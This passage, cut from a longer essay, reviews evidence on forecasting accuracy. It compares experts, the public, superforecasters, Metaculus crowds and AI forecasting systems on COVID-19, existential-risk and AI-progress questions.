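| Deaths per 1,000 infections, worldwide | 4.55 | 10 | 50 |
| Deaths per 1,000 infections, UK | 11.8 | 9.5 | 40 |

Only the number of deaths is an official count. Recchia and colleagues estimated the other three outcomes from infection fatality rates that researchers at Imperial College published in October 2020. Experts also had their smallest advantage on the deaths question. They did far better than the public on the other three, perhaps because only the experts had seen early estimates of the fatality rate.

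Both groups were overconfident. For each question, participants gave a range that they thought had a 75% chance of containing the outcome, so about three of every four ranges should have contained it. On average, only 1.8 of every four did for the experts and 0.5 for the public. Members of the public who scored in the top quarter on a numeracy test averaged only 0.7.

When the researchers combined the ranges within each group, the experts' pool beat the pool of highly numerate laypeople on all four questions, even though the laypeople's pool was more than four times as large. Averaging cancels out mistakes in different directions, but it can't help much when most people make the same mistake, such as greatly underestimating the number of infections.

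These results don't contradict the good performance of Metaculus users, because the people and the tasks were very different. Recchia and colleagues recruited the public through survey companies, and participants answered the questions once, as part of a longer questionnaire. Some found the instructions hard to follow, and nobody had much reason to be accurate. Users of forecasting sites choose questions that interest them and can spend days looking up data and revising their forecasts. They also see what others predict and are later scored. Recchia and colleagues said their findings shouldn't be taken to mean that experts without forecasting training would beat large groups of practiced forecasters.

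A disease-forecasting tournament that ran from January 2019 to March 2020 also suggests that practice matters. Its 562 participants answered 61 questions about 19 diseases on a platform built by Hypermind, a forecasting company. Just over half were public-health professionals. About 132 others were experienced forecasters whom Hypermind had vetted, and only a few of them had a background in health.

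Of the ten best participants, four were public-health professionals, three had another health background, and three were Hypermind forecasters who reported no health background. The winner was both a public-health professional and a Hypermind forecaster. Hypermind forecasters took five of the ten places, although they made up less than a quarter of the participants. However, ten people is a small sample, and the ranking partly reflected how active people were, since they could gain points each day on each question.

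The method of combining forecasts greatly affected accuracy in this tournament. On the 54 questions open to everyone, the median participant had a Brier score of 0.465 (lower is better), no better than spreading probability evenly over the answers. A simple average of everyone's forecasts scored 0.331. An algorithm that gave more weight to recent forecasts and to people with good records, then made the combined forecast more confident, scored 0.245, better than any individual.

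### A review of forecasters against experts

In *Comparing top forecasters and domain experts* (2022), the research consultancy Arb and the Effective Altruism Forum users technicalities and Misha_Yagudin looked for all the studies that could settle whether skilled forecasters beat experts. They were almost certain that skilled forecasters beat the general public, but found surprisingly little evidence comparing skilled forecasters with experts. In some studies the experts had goals other than accuracy, and in others there were too few experts to form a good pool.

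Only one comparison set a crowd of forecasters against a crowd of experts, which was considered necessary for a fair test. In that comparison, an unpublished extension of the research on the Hypermind tournament, the forecasters had an advantage of about 3%.

The reviewers also examined a popular claim that superforecasters beat US intelligence analysts by 30%. The claim comes from a study by Goldstein and colleagues, who compared the Good Judgment Project's forecasts with those from a prediction market where intelligence analysts traded contracts on future events. The project's best method for combining forecasts weighted people by their records and other characteristics and pushed the combined probabilities toward 0 or 1. When the project's forecasters used a prediction market too, they did about as well as the analysts. So at least part of the 30% came from how the project combined its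 forecasts.

The review at first credited this result to superforecasters. A reader objected that the method drew on thousands of ordinary forecasters and only a few dozen superforecasters. After some discussion, technicalities and colleagues corrected the post. A representative of Good Judgment later confirmed that the study had no pool made up only of superforecasters.

Warren Hatch of Good Judgment replied that it was difficult to draw conclusions about superforecasting from research that mostly didn't include superforecasters. This objection applies equally to the COVID-19 studies, none of which tested superforecasters as a separate group. Hatch also argued for using both superforecasters and experts wherever possible, rather than choosing between them.

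## What resolved forecasts about AI show

Most of the 2021 COVID-19 questions resolved within weeks, based on official counts. Forecasters soon learned how accurate they had been, and they could start their next forecast from the latest count.

Questions about AI often take years to resolve. In 2019, the funder Open Philanthropy commissioned 111 questions on AI progress from Metaculus. Their horizons ranged from six months to more than six years, and only 69 of the questions had a clear answer by June 2023 (Prieto, 2023, *Takeaways from the Metaculus AI Progress Tournament*). People who wait that long for a score get few chances to learn from their mistakes. *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* (Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock, 2022) describes a similar problem with forecasts of catastrophes, where feedback is slow and it is hard to find short-term events that can stand in for the long-term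 outcome.

Many AI questions also concern things that have never happened before, so forecasters have no past frequency to work from. And the answer can depend on how the question defines a milestone. In a 2022 tournament, which the Forecasting Research Institute describes in *What did forecasters get right and wrong*, one question was whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom would affirm by 2030 that artificial general intelligence exists. A forecaster could predict perfectly what AI systems will be able to do in 2030 and still get this question wrong by misjudging what Bostrom would count as general intelligence.

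The vaccine questions from 2020 were the pandemic questions most similar to questions about AI. They were about a first-time event that was months away, and both experts and trained forecasters expected it to happen later than it did.

### Generalists or specialists

Forecasting platforms keep scored records and combine many views, which is as useful for AI as for epidemics. Users can also revise a forecast on the day a new model comes out, while answers to an expert survey stay fixed. In the 2022 tournament, the median of the participants' forecasts was about one standard deviation more accurate than a typical individual's.

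In their review of forecasters and experts, technicalities and colleagues suggested that expertise might help in forecasting machine learning. Their main reason was that people need to understand the technology to predict how much models will improve as developers make them larger, or what new abilities will emerge. They also considered the evidence favoring generalists in other subjects weak.

They proposed recruiting machine-learning researchers who were excited about forecasting and then selecting the best by their results, so they weren't arguing for credentials over track records. They gave the idea a confidence of only 40%.

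### The 2022 tournament

The best test so far is the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which the Forecasting Research Institute ran from June to October 2022. Roughly half of its 169 participants were superforecasters, and the rest were experts on threats such as AI, climate change, nuclear war and pandemics. *Results from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* reports that participants had incentives both to forecast accurately and to give reasons that improved other people's forecasts.

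In September 2025, the institute published scores for the 38 of 172 questions that had resolved by the middle of that year. Superforecasters were almost exactly as accurate as experts answering questions in their own field. The most and least accurate groups of participants were only 0.18 standard deviations apart, which was not a statistically significant difference. Superforecasters and experts did far better than a sample of educated members of the public.

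However, individual participants failed to beat two simple rules, one that predicted no change and one that extended the current trend. The Forecasting Research Institute attributes this partly to the choice of questions. Many were about unlikely events that didn't happen or quantities that change slowly, which made it hard for anyone to stand out.

On AI, the two groups were not equally accurate. Both underestimated progress, and superforecasters underestimated it more. The institute reported the probabilities that each group had given to what actually happened on four tests of AI systems:

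| Test | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| MATH (competition mathematics problems) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| MMLU (multiple-choice questions on many academic subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
| QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-level performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| *Average* | 9.7% | 24.6% |

The experts' probabilities were between 2.2 and 3.7 times as high as the superforecasters'. If the four outcomes had been independent, we could multiply these ratios, and the results would favor the experts by a factor of about 65. But all four depended largely on how quickly language models improved, so anyone who underestimated that would have been too low on every test. If we treat the four as a single question, the results favor the experts by a factor of only two to four.

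In *Comparing Forecasting Track Records for AI Benchmarking*, Metaculus warns against treating questions from a single-topic tournament as independent. The Forecasting Research Institute's summary doesn't report how correlated the AI questions were or how many there were, though it mentions indicators of AI progress besides the four tests.

The experts may also have done better on AI because they expected faster progress in general. They did worse than superforecasters on climate technology, where progress was slow. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 per kilogram in 2024, while the median forecast was $4.50 for superforecasters and $3.50 for experts. Machines that remove carbon dioxide from the air captured 0.01 million tonnes that year, while the median forecast was 0.32 million for superforecasters and 0.60 million for experts. People may tend to enter a field because they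 believe it will advance quickly. If so, experts' forecasts will look good in fields that do advance quickly, even if the experts don't understand those fields better.

In 2021, Jacob Steinhardt, a machine-learning professor, ran a contest in which professional forecasters predicted AI scores on the MATH and MMLU benchmarks. Progress was much faster than they expected, and they underestimated it again in a follow-up contest for 2023. But according to *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025), experts underestimated it even more, which counts against the idea that expertise helps people forecast machine learning.

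The conflict may be due to who the experts were. A tournament on existential risk probably attracts people who take the possibility of very powerful AI seriously, and they may expect faster progress than most machine-learning researchers do. In Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* (2026), Scott Alexander writes that "AI experts" have predicted the course of AI better than superforecasters have. He has a similar group in mind, since he counts many safety advocates among these experts.

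The correlations between tournament participants' accuracy on the resolved questions and their estimates of various risks by 2100 were all close to zero. The institute concluded that short-term accuracy so far provides limited evidence about whose long-term forecasts are credible. More questions will resolve in 2030, including the one about Bostrom, to which superforecasters gave a 1% chance and experts 9%.

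### Metaculus' record on AI questions

The tournament's participants were a selected group. The main evidence about the public crowd is a 2023 analysis by Metaculus staff. It covered 64 yes-or-no questions about AI and 88 questions with a number or date as the answer.

On the yes-or-no questions, the community prediction had an average Brier score of 0.207. Metaculus used a version of the score that runs from 0 to 1 and is the squared difference between the probability of "yes" and the outcome, so always saying 50% would score 0.25. Another forecast, which gave more weight to users with good records and moved the result closer to 0% or 100%, scored 0.182.

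An earlier analysis had used only some of these questions, found a score of 0.237 and described the crowd as close to chance. Metaculus staff replied that even a perfectly calibrated forecaster scores badly when the outcomes are very uncertain. If the right probability is p, the expected score is:

p × (1 − p)

This is worse than 0.207 for any probability between about 30% and 70%. In a simulation in which the crowd's probabilities were exactly right, its score on these 64 questions was worse than 0.207 almost a quarter of the time. So the score is consistent with good calibration but doesn't establish it.

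However, always saying 50% is a low standard. If 30% of the questions had resolved "yes", someone who said 30% every time would have scored 0.21, about the same as the crowd. A fairer test would compare the crowd with a simple rule like this, or with experts who answered the same questions.

The crowd did better on questions about numbers and dates. Metaculus staff treated each forecast as a series of yes-or-no forecasts, one for each possible value, about whether the answer would be no higher than that value. They then averaged the Brier scores. The community prediction scored 0.096, compared with 0.172 for spreading probability evenly over the allowed range. The alternative forecast did slightly worse than the community prediction, at 0.103. One analyst explained in a comment that the crowd was already overconfident on the worst questions, and the adjustment made this worse under some scoring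 rules.

These questions covered much more than what AI systems can do. Some were about funding, laws, export bans or the popularity of research fields. Metaculus staff warned that a good record across all of them doesn't guarantee accuracy on any particular AI question.

Prieto found that the 69 resolved forecasts on the Open Philanthropy questions were neither too high nor too low on average, because errors in opposite directions cancelled out. The crowd had underestimated progress on benchmarks, which are standard tests of AI systems, and overestimated growth in computing power and in the number of research papers. Prieto doubted that some of the measures other than benchmarks had much to do with AI progress. The computing questions, for instance, were mostly about supercomputers that run scientific simulations.

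The crowd's forecasts were also less accurate than usual for Metaculus, even though the tournament had prize money. Prieto used a log score on which an even spread of probability gets 0 and higher scores are better. The tournament forecasts averaged 0.70, compared with 2.17 for all the site's resolved questions about numbers and dates. About 70% of the tournament forecasts scored above 0.

Peter Mühlbacher of Metaculus objected that 70% is better than it sounds. For example, even a perfect forecast of the sum of two dice beats an even spread over the 11 possible totals only two times out of three. The perfect forecast gives 2, 3, 4, 10, 11 and 12 a lower probability than the even spread does, and one of those totals comes up a third of the time. He also pointed out that many of the AI questions closed more than a year before they resolved, which is unusual on Metaculus and makes the comparison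 with other questions unfair.

Some of the crowds were small. One set of AI questions in *An examination of Metaculus' resolved AI predictions* had a median of only 12 predictions at the point used for scoring, compared with 39 for the other questions. But crowd size may not explain the errors, because Prieto found no correlation between accuracy and the number of forecasters, which ranged from about 25 to 100.

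### AI systems as forecasters

The Forecasting Research Institute also runs the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, a repeated survey of AI scientists, industry leaders, economists, policy researchers and superforecasters. The institute does not appear to have published accuracy scores for the panel yet, but we can already compare one of its forecasts with what happened.

In a survey published in February 2026, the institute asked when AI systems would beat superforecasters on ForecastBench, a test that Karger, Bastani and colleagues designed to measure how well AI systems predict future events. The median answer was 2028 for superforecasters, 2030 for experts and 2033 for the public. Five months later, the institute reported in *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* that several systems were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters. Even the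 earliest of the three dates now looks late, although matching superforecasters is not the same as beating them. The superforecasters came closest this time, perhaps because they know forecasting best.

The institute's blog post about the survey called superforecasters the "most bullish group" on automated forecasting. Good Judgment objected in *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* that the full report gave a different impression. Many who expected AI to pass the test early also thought passing it would mean little. They noted that the superforecasters' score came from a single round in 2024, that many questions were about data-rich subjects such as weather and share prices, and that with so many AI systems taking the test, one would eventually pass by luck.

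The first of these objections also applies to the July result. AI systems and superforecasters have answered different questions, two years apart, so the institute has to adjust for difficulty. About half of the questions come from prediction markets and forecasting platforms. For these, the institute subtracts the Brier score of the market price from the forecaster's score. If the market gave an event 80% and it happened, the market scores (1 − 0.8)², or 0.04. A forecaster who said 90% scores 0.01, which becomes −0.03 after the adjustment. A negative adjusted score means the forecaster was more accurate than the market.

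The institute acknowledged that the comparison becomes less reliable with time and said it would collect new superforecasts in the fall. Good Judgment added in *Not So Fast* that the superforecasters had worked mostly alone and done little updating, although discussion and revision are important parts of their method. It also warned that AI systems might be copying the market prices that the test shows them. One model's forecasts had a correlation of 0.994 with those prices.

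*The Copier Line* (Dominus, 2026) tested whether forecasters added anything to market prices. Of 527 entries, 442 were significantly less accurate than the market, and none was demonstrably more accurate after a correction for the number of entries tested. The two that came closest were the superforecasters' median, with an adjusted score of −0.017, and a system from the company Cassi AI, with −0.022. The superforecasters had seen those prices, and their score is based on only 57 resolved market questions.

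Live contests avoid the problem of old human forecasts. Hindustan Times reported in *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters* that an AI system won the Metaculus Cup in September 2026, the first time one had done so. In July, Metaculus users had given AI a 15% chance of winning the summer contest. But the Cup has only about fifty questions, so luck strongly affects who wins.

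Metaculus also compares a team of ten professional forecasters with a team of the ten best AI systems. *FutureEval Spring Results* reports that the professionals' lead fell from 20 points per question in the second quarter of 2025 to 1.25 in spring 2026. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports a lead of 0.26 that summer. Neither of the 2026 differences was statistically significant, but the spring result's 95% confidence interval runs from a lead of 4.9 points for the professionals to one of 2.4 for the AI systems, which excludes a gap as large as the previous year's.

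Four of the ten professionals scored higher than every AI system. The summer results also show that a larger crowd isn't always better. A team of all 274 AI systems finished 12 points behind the professionals because the many weaker systems lowered the average.

None of these results shows that AI systems, or the people they compete with, are good at predicting AI. AI is only one of 17 categories in Metaculus' comparison, which also include elections, sports and space. If 6 of 100 questions are about AI, a forecaster who loses to a rival by 20 points on each of them but wins by 2 points on each of the other 94 will still finish 68 points ahead. In the 2022 tournament, superforecasters likewise matched experts overall despite doing worse on the four AI tests.

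In *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, Alexander (2026) calls AI a "forecasting anomaly", a field where methods that work well elsewhere seem to fail, though he notes that some experts disagree. He reports that in the summer of 2026, leading human and AI forecasters gave a 5% chance that AI would solve one of the Millennium Problems by the end of the year. These are a set of famous open problems in mathematics, and AI has since solved one. Forecasters had also underestimated AI's progress in Steinhardt's two contests, on Metaculus' benchmark questions, and in the 2022 tournament, which makes bad luck a less likely explanation for this miss.
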